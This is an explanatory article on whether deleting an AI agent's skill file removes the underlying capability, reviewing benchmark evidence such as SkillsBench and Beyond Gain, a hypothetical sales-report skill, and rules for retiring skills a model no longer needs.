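# Whether deleting an agent's skill file removes the underlying capability

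## What a skill file contains and what deleting it could remove

An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads when it meets a certain kind of task. The agent consists of an underlying large language model, which writes text and chooses the next step, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its files and loads its skills. The skill is a folder on a disk, separate from the model, so anyone with access to that disk can delete it quickly without retraining the model. The agent may still be able to do the task afterward, if the model could already do it without the skill or can work out again what the folder contained.

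Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched the skill format in October 2025 and opened it as a standard for other agents that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares building a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. Public collections of skills have grown quickly since the launch. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five platforms, the largest of which holds more than 700,000 skills.

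### The folder and how an agent reads it

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official description of the format, requires only a text file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that gives the skill's name and describes, in at most 1,024 characters, what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any form the author likes. The skill's folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates or lookup tables. Two optional header fields concern things outside the folder. One names requirements such as network access or particular software, and the other, still experimental, lists tools the skill may use without further approval.

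An agent reads a skill in stages. At startup, the harness places the name and description of every installed skill in the model's context, the text it receives as input. This takes about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads all of SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It opens the remaining files only if the task needs them. In Anthropic's example, a PDF skill keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file and includes a Python script that lists the fields in a form. The agent can run that script without loading the script or the PDF into its context.

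Because a skill loads in stages, what deleting it removes depends on when the deletion happens. If someone deletes the folder between sessions, the next session starts without even the description. If they delete it mid-session, any instructions the agent has already read stay in its context. If the agent ran a script without reading it, only the script's output remains.

Deleting a skill also leaves the agent's tools in place. A tool performs a single operation, such as a web search or writing a file, while a skill holds the know-how for using tools in a certain order and for a certain purpose. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, put this formally and write a skill as

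S = (C, π, T, R)

Here C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that chooses the agent's next action based on what it has seen and done so far, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface (name, inputs, outputs) through which the agent or another skill can call it. According to the paper, without C the skill cannot activate on its own, without T a caller cannot tell when to resume, without R no program can call the skill, and without π only a label is left. Deleting the folder removes the stored version of all four, but an agent that could run code and open files before the deletion can still do so afterwards.

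### What the contents are worth once the file is gone

A hypothetical company has a skill for quarterly sales reports. Its SKILL.md lists standard spreadsheet steps: group the sales by region, add them up, compare them with the previous quarter, and draw a chart. It also includes a house rule to round every line to the nearest 500 dollars before adding. Three regions with sales of 1,300 dollars each therefore appear as 1,500 each and 4,500 in total, whereas rounding after adding would give 4,000. The skill also has a script that builds the workbook in the finance department's preferred layout and fetches the figures from the company's database with a stored access key.

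| Content | In the reporting skill | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| General procedure | Group, add, compare, chart | The model's existing knowledge, most likely |
| Specific facts and parameters | Round each line to the nearest 500 dollars, then add | Another document, a person, or a check that exposes wrong guesses |
| Executable code | The script that builds the workbook | A new script, perhaps with small differences |
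| Access | The key to the sales database | Another valid key, or another copy of the data |

Of everything in a skill file, general procedures are what a capable model most likely knows already. Jiang and colleagues describe agents without skills as working out the same procedures again for every task, using tokens each time. Losing a script can be similar, since a model that writes code can write another one. But this reduces consistency, because the old script did the same thing on every run and its replacement may behave differently in cases nobody has tested.

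The rounding rule is harder, because a model could name it as one of several plausible conventions, but nothing in its training would single out the one this company uses. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, a post about a tool for testing skills, makes a related distinction. Some skills help the model do something it cannot do, or cannot do consistently, and these may become redundant as models improve. Others record how a team sequences steps that the model can already perform individually, and Anthropic expects these to last longer. If a skill of the second kind is deleted, the agent can still perform each step, but the finished report can come out wrong.

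Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, divide the contents differently because they want to find skills that a model no longer needs. They separate the capability that a skill teaches from connecting text and from details specific to one entry, such as a project's filename. They hold that these details teach nothing, which is a reasonable view when the aim is to tidy a library. But the filename may matter more than the lesson when the aim is to know what a deletion destroys, because a model can often reconstruct a lesson but has no basis for reconstructing an arbitrary name.

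*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the parts of a skill file differ in value. The experimenters sorted the items in each existing skill by whether they also appeared in versions that the model wrote by itself. Deleting the items missing from the model's versions lowered the pass rate by an average of 4.6 percentage points across two models. Deleting a similar amount of the other content raised it by only 0.6 points. The rest of the skill stayed in place throughout, so these numbers don't measure the effect of deleting a whole file.

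Deletion affects access differently from everything else in the folder. Deleting a file that contains a key destroys that copy, but the database will keep accepting the key until someone revokes it, and the agent may find another copy in a configuration file. If the skill only named the database and the harness held the key, deleting the skill would not affect access. Once the company revokes the key, the agent can't retrieve sales figures even if it knows the deleted instructions perfectly.

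### Three meanings of "the capability"

People discussing whether a capability has been deleted can easily misunderstand each other, because "capability" can refer to the skill file, the knowledge in the file, or success at the task. Deletion removes the file, though backups and other copies may remain. The knowledge may survive in the model's weights (the numerical values set by training) or in other documents. Even without that knowledge, the agent may still succeed, because there is often another way to do the job. For example, an agent that has lost the workbook script and never writes a new one could still fill in last quarter's workbook cell by cell.

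Experiments mostly observe whether an agent succeeds, so what it knows has to be inferred from its scores. Benchmarks such as SkillsBench run agents with and without their skills, and the difference between the two scores is the gain. Wang and colleagues call a skill internalized for a model when the capability it teaches is already available to that model. To test for this, they withhold the skill and score only the parts of the task that require information from the skill that a competent engineer could not reliably supply otherwise. About 31 percent of the scoring items in one of their two task collections, and about 51 percent in the other, did not meet this requirement. Any competent attempt would satisfy those items, which check, for instance, that a file exists or that the code compiles, so an agent could pass them all without knowing anything the skill contained.

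### Four outcomes of a deletion

Suppose the company deletes the reporting skill and then asks its agent for the next report.

The agent may succeed on the first try. If the manager attaches a spreadsheet and wants unrounded totals by region with a chart, the standard steps are enough and the model can carry them out without the skill file, so nobody would notice that the file was gone.

An agent that has lost its skill file may still succeed by rebuilding what the file contained. Suppose the finance department's software rejects any workbook whose totals disagree with its own. The agent adds the lines and then rounds the total, and the software rejects the workbook. The agent writes a new script and tries other conventions until it rounds each line to the nearest 500 dollars before adding, and the workbook passes. The task took more time and computation because of the deletion, but the agent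 can now save what it found as a new skill so that it doesn't have to repeat the search.

Without such a check, the agent may need hints, meaning partial information about the deleted skill. A catalogue might still hold the skill's old one-line description, with the words "rounded by line". A related skill for expense reports might mention the 500-dollar figure. Neither contains the procedure, but together with what the model already has, they could be enough.

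The agent may instead fail. Without a check or a hint, it will probably round in the ordinary way and deliver a report that looks fine but shows 4,000 dollars where the house rule gives 4,500. Neither the agent nor a casual reader has any reason to suspect the error. Revoking the database key causes a more obvious failure, because the agent has no figures to report, but that failure doesn't result from deleting the skill file.

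Deleting the same folder can lead to any of these outcomes. The cases differed in the request, the feedback and the other documents the agent could reach, so a finding that "the agent recovered" or "the agent failed" describes an agent in a particular setting rather than a property of the file.

### Does moving know-how into files make it removable?

*Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), gives the most developed account of why agents keep know-how outside the model. It defines externalization as moving work that the model would otherwise do internally into lasting structures that people can inspect and reuse. The review provides good material for arguing either that deleting a skill file removes the underlying capability or that it doesn't.

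One reason to expect deletion to work is that a skill file stores knowledge explicitly, while a model's weights spread it over billions of parameters. Changing one fact in the weights takes retraining or some form of editing, which risks side effects, and the result is difficult to audit. People can read a skill file, revise it, keep versions of it and roll it back. If a piece of know-how exists only in that file, deleting the file removes it, and the operator can see exactly what was removed. The company's rounding rule is a good example.

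However, the file may only spare the model some effort. Zhou and colleagues say that skills do not mainly expand the set of actions available to an agent. A model may be able in principle to do a task but still have to reconstruct the workflow on every run, so it skips steps, uses tools unreliably and stops at inconsistent points. They compare this to the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's example of a shopping list, which does not enlarge anyone's memory but replaces the hard task of recalling items with the easier one of recognising them. On this view, an agent without its skill file is less reliable but can still do the task. They describe this part of their argument as primarily theoretical. They add that better models can make external components redundant, in which case deleting a skill file may hurt one model but not its successor.

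The analogy leaves out who wrote the list. A shopper who wrote it can probably reproduce most of it, but one who got it from somebody else may never have known what was on it. Similarly, the review describes some skills that human experts write and others that a system distils from records of the agent's own successful runs. The agent's behaviour produced the know-how in the second kind and could produce it again, more easily if the records still exist. So the case for expecting deletion to work seems strongest for skills that contain an expert's or an organisation's private knowledge, and weak for skills that a model could have written alone.

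Deleting a skill file could also remove safeguards, a risk the removal argument tends to omit. Zhou and colleagues include constraints in a skill's contents, such as tests that must pass, limits on scope and evidence to produce before finishing. If the reporting skill required a manager's approval before the agent sent anything out, deleting it would also delete that requirement. The agent could then still be able to write and send reports without being instructed to wait for approval.

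Zhou and colleagues never claim that deleting a skill removes the underlying ability, so anyone who cites their review for that claim is adding their own inference. They come closest when they propose ablation studies, which would remove individual components of a harness and measure how far performance drops, and when they remark that future harnesses might prune components that have become redundant. They also note that an agent may keep following outdated instructions after a skill file is updated, because of cached summaries or earlier text in the session, though they concede that direct evidence for this in skills is limited.

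### Measuring what comes back

The recovery fraction expresses how much of the lost performance an agent or model regains:

recovery fraction = (score after recovery − score after removal) / (original score − score after removal)

For a deleted skill, the original score is the score with the skill and the score after removal is the score without it, so the denominator of the recovery fraction equals the gain from the skill. Suppose the agent passes 80 percent of reporting tasks with the skill, 50 percent immediately after deletion, and 71 percent once it has rebuilt some of the content. The recovery fraction is (71 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 21 / 30, or 0.7. A value of 0 means the agent regained nothing, and 1 means it regained everything. The value exceeds 1 if the rebuilt version is better than the original, and is negative if the agent does worse with the rebuilt version than with no skill.

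The recovery fraction is unreliable when removing the skill barely lowers the score. If the scores with and without the skill are 52 and 50, each percentage point of random variation moves the fraction by a half, and if they are equal the fraction is undefined. The fraction also doesn't show how well the agent performs without the skill. An agent whose score falls from 95 to 90 and stays there has a recovery fraction of 0, although it can still do nearly all of the work. The fraction should therefore appear beside the raw scores.

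The same formula applies to experiments that try to remove knowledge from the model itself. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or abilities. This usually alters the model's weights, whereas deleting a skill leaves them unchanged. Relearning means briefly training an unlearned model further, known as fine-tuning, to see whether the removed knowledge returns. If a small amount of training brings back much more than the training examples contained, the unlearning probably suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. In such an experiment, the original score comes from the model before unlearning, and the score after recovery comes from the model after fine-tuning.

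## Agents run with and without their skills

In a paired design, an agent attempts the same task with and without a skill, using the same model and harness. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist at least an hour.

Each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated copy of an operating system that holds the task's data), a folder of skills, and a verifier (a set of automatic checks hidden from the agent). For every run, the benchmark's software builds a new container and gives the agent the instruction. Only the aided runs include the skills folder. The instruction never mentions a skill, so the agent has to notice the folder's contents itself. A run passes only if its output satisfies every check.

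An agent whose skill file has been deleted may have used the skill before, unlike the unaided agent, which never had it. This makes no difference if the agent starts every session fresh, because using a skill doesn't change the model's weights. It would matter if the agent kept notes or logs from earlier sessions, but Li and colleagues rule this out by destroying the container after each run.

### The size of the loss in SkillsBench

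Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness. They ran every configuration on every task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. On average, agents passed 33.9 percent of runs without skills and 50.5 percent with them, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Agents without skills therefore passed about two thirds as often as agents with them.

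Every configuration did worse without skills, but by very different amounts. These five include the largest and smallest gains (the gains come from unrounded scores):

| Model | Harness | Unaided score (%) | Aided score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 |
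| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored nearly the same without skills in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, as in the open-source OpenHands, but the same skills raised its score by 7 points more in Claude Code. How much an agent loses when its skill file is deleted therefore depends partly on how well its harness used the skill. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained the least from skills, but that doesn't show it already knew their content. It opened a task's skills in only 46.4 percent of the runs where they were available, and it passed fewer than a third of the runs in which it opened them.

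Stronger models also leave skills unread. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured the effect on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35.4 percent with no skills, 51.2 percent when it could choose whether to open them, and 55.4 percent when the researchers told it to load them all. Comparing runs with and without access to skills can therefore understate how much a skill helps an agent that reads it.

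The loss also varies by subject. In natural science, the pass rate was 70.8 percent with skills and 42.0 percent without, a gap of 28.8 points. In mathematics and operations research, the rates were 55.4 and 45.7 percent, a gap of 9.7 points. Li and colleagues suggest that models depend more on skills for specialised scientific procedures because they see fewer of them during training. This is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it because the two domains contain only 14 and 8 tasks, and better-written science skills could produce the same pattern.

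### Two tasks at opposite ends

The pass rate fell most without the skill on a task about prefix caching, in which a language model server saves its work on the start of one prompt and reuses it for later prompts that start the same way. Agents passed 51 of 54 runs with the skill (94.4 percent) and 1 of 54 without it (1.9 percent). Each set of 54 consisted of three runs for each of 18 configurations. The skill includes a script with default settings that its author had already calibrated. An agent that writes its own script has to choose these settings itself and probably chooses different ones. Still, the one pass without the skill shows that at least one configuration could do the task unaided.

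On a task called exam-block-sequencing, removing the skill raised the pass rate by 7.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without the skill and concluded that its generic recipe had replaced a more direct approach that agents use on their own. But the difference is four passes in 54 runs, which could easily be chance. Agents did better without skills on 13 of the benchmark's 87 tasks, and never by more than 7.4 points.

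### What the unaided agents lacked

The ten tasks with the largest gains average 67.0 points. Li and colleagues audited the runs on these tasks to see which parts of the skills had produced the gains.

| Task | Unaided (%) | Aided (%) | What the skill supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a prefix cache | 1.9 | 94.4 | A script with calibrated default settings |
| Analysing hedge funds' regulatory filings | 0.0 | 68.5 | Where to get the filings, how they are laid out, how to compare quarters |
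| Finding river stations at risk of flooding | 1.9 | 68.5 | The right statistical distribution and the code to fit it |
| Parsing the structure of a 3D file | 0.0 | 59.3 | The exact file format that the verifier inspects |
| Scheduling a factory around machine downtime | 0.0 | 55.6 | How to set up the constraints and the solver |

Without the flood skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution. The skill named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard for estimating how often rivers flood. Since this standard is published, a model may well be able to explain it when asked. If so, the agents lacked only the knowledge that this task called for it, which is much less to recover than the method itself.

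Some of the missing content had more to do with the verifier than with the subject. Li and colleagues advise skill authors to concentrate on details that the verifier checks and that an agent can't infer, such as the file format in the 3D task. An agent that does the analysis correctly but saves it in the wrong format fails, just like one that can't do the analysis. Near misses also count as failures. One run on an earthquake task scored zero despite passing seven of the eight checks, because the agent identified the right earthquake and used the right formula but used a wrong coordinate for the plate boundary.

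Liu and colleagues argue that the benchmark's skills fit its tasks too closely. One task asks for the days on which river stations flooded, and its three skills together supply the command for downloading water levels, the web address of the flood thresholds, and code for counting flooding days. Liu and colleagues consider this almost a written solution. Li and colleagues required each skill to apply to a whole class of problems and rejected submissions whose skills contained a task's filenames, constants or expected outputs. But a skill can avoid stating the answer and still cover every step a particular task needs. Deleting one of these skills probably lowers an agent's performance more than deleting a general guide to hydrology would.

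### Public software-engineering skills

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, found a far smaller loss. They matched each of 49 public software-engineering skills with a real code project and prepared at least ten tasks per skill, about 565 in all. They tested only one configuration, Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent passed 91.0 percent of tasks with the skills and 89.8 percent without them, a difference of 1.2 points.

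For 39 of the 49 skills, the pass rate was the same in both conditions. With 24 of these, the agent passed every task either way, so deleting the skill would not change its success on those tasks. With the other 15, it got the same imperfect score either way, such as 36.4 percent for a spreadsheet skill. Han and colleagues suspect that these tasks require something the skill doesn't supply, such as complex multi-step reasoning, or that the tests are brittle. The pass rate could also be unchanged because the agent never opened the skill file, which it had to find on its own.

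An agent can score the same with and without a skill but use very different numbers of tokens. With a skill for making Python programs resilient to failures, the agent passed every task using an average of 119,000 tokens. It also passed every task without the skill but used an average of 529,000, so deleting the skill would more than quadruple token use without changing the result. A skill for monitoring traffic between services had the opposite effect. The agent again passed every task in both conditions, but it used 733,000 tokens with the skill and 133,000 without it.

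Only seven skills raised the pass rate. The largest gain, 30 points, came from a skill for calculating financial risk. Three skills lowered the pass rate by 9 or 10 points, or one task out of 10 or 11 in each case. In one of these failures, the agent had to write two configuration entries for Linkerd, a system that manages traffic between services. It chose the right version number and protocol without the skill, but when given the skill it copied the wrong ones from a template, invented a field, and added an entry nobody had asked for.

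The gain on SkillsBench's software engineering tasks was 11.6 points, almost ten times what Han and colleagues found. Selection probably explains much of the difference. SkillsBench's reviewers wanted tasks that are much easier with skills, and they rejected tasks where agents did equally well with and without them. They also chose good skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their own quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Han and colleagues chose skills they could test and did not require that the skills help.

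The 16.6-point average in SkillsBench is therefore probably too high for a typical public skill. The 1.2-point figure may be too low for harder work, because an agent that already passes 89.8 percent of tasks has little room to improve. Han and colleagues' instructions also named the files to change and the criteria for success, so even without a skill, the agent had details that an ordinary user might leave out.

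### Why agents do worse without a skill

Li and colleagues concede that some of the gain from a skill might come from the extra text it adds to the model's input. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) provides evidence on this from experiments on logic and mathematics problems. Paraphrasing or renaming a skill left its effect largely the same, but replacing its content while keeping the name made the largest gains collapse. When a skill helps a lot, the agent therefore seems to depend on the procedure in it.

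The procedure in a skill file may not be new to the agent. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 528 matched sets of runs, and agents succeeded 59.1 percent of the time without a skill and 61.9 percent with one. A language model judged how each skill had affected its run. The skill had mainly given the agent a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks, in 65.7 percent of cases, and had supplied knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5 percent. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3 percent of runs without a skill to 0.2 percent with one.

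This supports the view that skills mostly make agents more reliable. However, Jiang, Huang and colleagues made their skills by summarising agents' own earlier runs. Such skills can hardly contain expert knowledge the agents had never come across, so the 4.5 percent figure doesn't apply to skills like the ones for floods and regulatory filings. The small average gain also combines results from good and bad skills. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59.4 percent of the time without skills, 75.5 percent with skills made from five successful runs, and 51.6 percent with skills made from five failed runs.

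A skill's value depends on the agent using it. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. On 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some of the nine model-harness combinations and hurt others. Their records of the runs suggest that a recommended procedure hinders an agent that struggles to carry it out or adapt it. An operator who wants to know how deleting a skill will affect an agent therefore has to test the deletion on that agent.

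### What a failed run leaves open

An agent that fails without its skill may still have the underlying capability. In the unaided runs, nobody tells the agent that anything is missing or asks it to rebuild the skill. It also doesn't see the verifier's results and can't carry anything over from one run to the next. In a separate condition, Li and colleagues had three configurations write their own skills, and scores fell below the unaided level.

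This matters because 90.3 percent of the failed unaided runs in SkillsBench failed at verification, meaning the agent finished its work but submitted a wrong answer. Only 1.9 percent ran out of time. An agent that learned its answer was wrong might have tried another method.

Three attempts are also few. An agent with a one-in-five chance of finding the right method on each independent attempt would still fail all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The attempts in SkillsBench probably vary less than independent attempts would, because Li and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next token at each step. All 54 unaided runs failed on the filings task. This is good evidence that these agents won't do the task unaided in ordinary use, but it doesn't show whether they could work out the procedure with more attempts and some feedback.

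## Telling a skill the model can do without from one that never worked

Deleting a skill can leave an agent's score unchanged because the agent always succeeds at the task or because it always fails. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed 7,554 public SkillsBench runs, which they sorted into 1,421 groups by configuration and task. In 705 groups, the average score was the same with and without the skill. The agent got full marks on every run in 193 of these groups and zero on every run in 458. Han and colleagues found a similar mix in a larger version of their software-engineering benchmark. In 1,313 pairs of runs, both runs passed every check, and in 1,398 both failed the same checks.

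In *Beyond Gain*, Wang and colleagues try to tell these cases apart. They want public skill collections to be able to retire a skill, which means no longer offering it to a particular model because that model can do without it.

### Two scores and three states

For each skill, a language model writes a task and a hidden checklist. The task states the goal but leaves out what the skill is supposed to supply, such as a parameter value or a required order of steps. An agent attempts the task three times without the skill and three times with it, and a language model marks every checklist item. Wang and colleagues ignore items that any competent attempt would satisfy and call the rest capability items.

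The unaided score U is the share of capability items the agent satisfies without the skill, averaged over its runs. The aided score A is the same share with the skill, and the gain is A − U. A typical task has eight capability items, so three runs give 24 marks. An agent that earns 18 of them without the skill has U = 18/24 = 0.75.

Wang and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high and anything under 0.4 as low, which gives three main states: "internalized", "skill works" and "uncovered". These counts are for their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, and cover the 844 skills whose tasks passed a validity check (explained below).

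| State | U | A | Skills | What deleting the file does to the tested work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internalized | High | High | 271 | The agent can still do it |
| Skill works | Low | High | 198 | The agent mostly fails, at least at first |
| Uncovered | Low | Low | 73 | The agent mostly failed already |
| Skill hurts | High | Low | 7 | The agent does better |
| In between | Other combinations | Other combinations | 295 | Depends on the two scores |

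Both scores were exactly 0 for 18 of the skills and exactly 1 for 82, so the gain was zero for all 100. Once the file is deleted, the agent's expected score on the task is U, whatever A was. Of these 100 skills, the capability therefore survives deletion only for the 82 where both scores were 1, while the agent continues to fail on the other 18.

### Why the gain cannot separate them

Wang and colleagues prove that no rule based on the gain alone can tell an internalized skill from an uncovered one when the two scores are equal. Every skill with A = U has a gain of zero, so the rule must either retire them all, including those that never worked, or keep them all, including those the model has fully absorbed. A rule based on the ratio of the scores has the same problem, because the ratio is also identical for all these skills.

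The gain is more informative when the agent nearly always succeeds with the skill. If A is 0.95, a gain of 0.05 means that U is 0.90, so the small gain shows that the model can manage alone. About 76 percent of the 844 skills had a high A, and ranking these by gain gives almost exactly the reverse of ranking them by U. In the remaining quarter, a small gain can also mean that the skill never worked.

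Running the same task more often doesn't fix this. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of passing a task, with or without the skill, and an operator retires any skill whose two pass rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. The operator retires this skill about 59 percent of the time with three runs per condition, and about 97 percent of the time with 100. The extra runs measure the skill's gain more accurately, but the true gain is zero, so the operator makes the same mistake more often. The operator could have seen from the unaided runs alone that the agent almost always fails.

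Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a rule of this kind in *Not All Skills Help*. They give an agent random subsets of a skill library and compare its success rate with and without each skill. They rewrite skills that help on some tasks and hurt on others, then remove any skill whose average effect across tasks is close to zero. *Beyond Gain* tests a simplified version of their rule, with one task per skill and no rewriting, that retires a skill when its gain is within 0.10 of zero. It retired 57.5 percent of the uncovered skills for Qwen3.6-27B, and between 59 and 65 percent for three other models.

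Removing those skills is reasonable if the aim is to make an agent perform better on a known set of tasks, as in *Not All Skills Help*, because a skill that never helps is clutter. But a skill's failure to help doesn't show that the model has learned its content. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, retire skills that contribute almost nothing while an agent is in training, and they note that such a skill may be redundant, noisy or obsolete rather than absorbed by the model.

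Wang and colleagues instead retire a skill when U is at least 0.8. By definition, this rule can't retire a skill that counts as uncovered on the same task, so they also checked it against a second task. The 124 skills with two scored tasks gave 29 cases where a skill was uncovered on one task and a rule could be applied to it on the other. The gain rule retired the skill in 45 percent of these cases and the U rule in 14 percent, so a high U can also mislead, but less often.

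The gain is still useful when combined with a second number. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) suggest removing a skill when an agent solves the task both with and without it and the difference is negligible. Wang and colleagues added a similar condition to the gain rule, requiring A to be at least 0.7, and the rule then retired no uncovered skills for any of the four models.

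In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw score mixes the quality of the skill with the strength of the agent and the leniency of the judge, and that subtraction cancels the last two. This is a reason to prefer the difference, and Wang and colleagues agree when the aim is to rank skills. But someone deciding whether to retire a skill needs to know the agent's own strength. That answers only the part of the objection about the agent, because a lenient judge still inflates U.

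### Tasks that don't need the skill

An agent can also get a high U because the task is easy. If a test of the reporting skill requires only unrounded totals by region, an agent can pass without knowing the rounding rule.

Wang and colleagues therefore trust a high U only if the skill helps some other model on the same task. They ran three more models, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with and without each skill. A task passes this validity gate if at least one of them gains more than 0.1 with the skill, which suggests that the skill contains something the task requires and some models lack.

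Of the 1,165 scorable tasks, 844 (72.4 percent) passed the gate. But among the 424 tasks where Qwen3.6-27B had a U of at least 0.8, only 52.6 percent passed. In nearly half of the tasks where this model seemed able to do without the skill, no other model benefited from it.

A skill can fail the gate even when the model has internalized it. If all the other models already know what the skill teaches, none of them will gain from it, so the skill gets no verdict. The gate may therefore miss the knowledge that models most widely share. Including a weaker model among the three makes this less likely.

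The gate can also let through easy items, since it is applied to whole tasks. In the tasks that passed, all four models satisfied 10 percent of the capability items on every unaided run. One of these items required a TypeScript file to avoid the catch-all type "any". The skill states this rule, but all four models followed it without the skill.

### How many skills a model can do without

Of the 844 skills whose tasks passed the gate, 26.4 percent had a U of at least 0.8 for Qwen3.6-27B. This is probably lower than the share in an ordinary skill collection, because Wang and colleagues filtered out easy tasks while building the dataset. Qwen3.6-27B attempted each new task once without the skill. If it passed more than half of the checklist, the task was too easy and the generator wrote another one. If the second task was also too easy, Wang and colleagues dropped the skill.

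They dropped 859 of 3,000 skills this way, the ones the model was most likely to have internalized. To estimate the effect, they wrote new tasks for 115 of the dropped skills without applying the filter. The model reached 0.8 unaided on 69.6 percent of these skills, compared with 40.4 percent of the skills they kept. Weighting the two rates by the number of skills in each group gives about 52 percent. But neither rate accounts for the validity gate, so some of those high scores come from tasks that don't need the skill.

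The filter also makes uncovered skills look more common than they are. Correcting for it lowers their overall share from 8.6 to 7.0 percent and their share of the skills the gain rule retires from 17.9 to 9.9 percent. The correction hardly changes the share of uncovered skills that the gain rule retires, which is 57.2 percent.

The tasks matter as much as the skills. In a second collection, taken from Shaposhnikov and colleagues' dataset, only 13.8 percent of skills reached 0.8 for the same model, even though it had neither the filter against easy tasks nor the validity gate. Its tasks depend more on their skills, with an average gain of 0.384, compared with 0.306 in the first collection.

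The answer also depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues applied the 0.8 threshold to all four models, 37 percent of skills were dispensable for at least one model but not for all. Any two models disagreed on 14 to 23 percent of skills. Chance variation between runs explains only part of this disagreement, since resampling one model's runs changed the verdict on 5 to 9 percent of skills. Of the skills retired for one model, another model needed and could successfully use 19 to 32 percent.

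General differences in strength between the four models explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in U, while 15 percent came from particular models being better or worse at particular skills, so a stronger model does not necessarily need fewer skills. Other experiments disagree on whether stronger models gain less from skills. Shaposhnikov and colleagues found that smaller models tended to gain more than larger ones in the same family. Cheng and colleagues found that a GPT model scored higher than a Qwen model without skills and also gained 3 to 8 points more from them. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), the same spreadsheet skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 1.8 points and Qwen3.5-35B's by 9.5.

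Whether the capability survives deletion therefore depends on the model. If an operator deletes a skill because one model no longer needs it and later switches to a cheaper model, the new model may need the skill.

### One task is a weak test of a skill

The reliability of U, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, is 0.90 across repeated runs of the same task but only 0.41 across two different tasks written for the same skill. This can happen when the tasks test different parts of the skill. For the reporting skill, one task might test the rounding rule and another the workbook layout, and a model could know one without the other.

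Wang and colleagues estimate how much of the error comes from the choice of task and how much from variation between runs. With t tasks per skill and r runs per task, the error variance of U is

error variance = 0.053 / t + 0.036 / (t × r)

Running one task three times gives 0.065. More runs of that task could lower this only to 0.053, because the choice of task would still matter. Running three tasks once each takes the same number of runs and gives 0.030. By their estimate, using three tasks instead of one would reduce the share of skills given a wrong verdict from 16.1 to 11.4 percent.

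A single task gives a more reliable score when U is near 0 or 1, where changing the task moved U by a median of only 0.07. A skill whose U is 0.2 from the threshold needs testing on about four tasks to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 10 percent.

The gain is even less stable, with a reliability of 0.15 across tasks. Skills that score high on one task tend to score high on another, both unaided and aided. Subtracting the unaided score from the aided score removes most of what the two have in common and leaves mainly noise.

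### Deleting the skills and running the benchmark

Wang and colleagues wrote a new test task for each of the 200 skills in SkillsBench to decide which ones Qwen3.6-27B could do without. After they excluded tests that gave away part of the answer or failed the validity gate, 59 skills remained. They then deleted the skills they judged the model could do without from every benchmark task that included them, left the other skills in place, and ran the agent again.

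They scored 81 benchmark tasks. They had excluded two others in advance because the checks on those tasks reward following the skill's procedure even when another method gives a correct result.

| Skills deleted | Tasks affected | Change in average reward (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 with U of at least 0.8 | 17 | +0.2 | −2.4 to +2.7 |
| 31 chosen by a gain rule | 25 | −0.6 | −3.1 to +1.7 |
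| Every skill | 81 | −19.1 | −27.0 to −11.3 |

Deleting every skill caused a clear loss, so the benchmark can detect the loss of skills the agent needs. Deleting the 18 skills judged internalized made no detectable difference. Those judgments came from separate test tasks, an important strength of the design because choosing and scoring on the same runs can produce a false gain. Zhang and Long used past SkillsBench runs to decide when to leave a skill out, then scored that policy on the same runs, and it seemed to improve results by 2 to 3 points. When they shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect, the policy still seemed to gain 4 to 7 points, because an agent that succeeded by luck without a skill looked as if it didn't need one.

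However, the interval for the 18 deletions describes the average over all 81 tasks, and the 64 tasks that contained none of the deleted skills count as exactly zero. A loss of 2.4 points averaged over all 81 tasks is equivalent to an average of about 11 points on the 17 tasks that lost a skill. The result is therefore compatible with a loss on the affected tasks more than half as large as the average loss from deleting everything.

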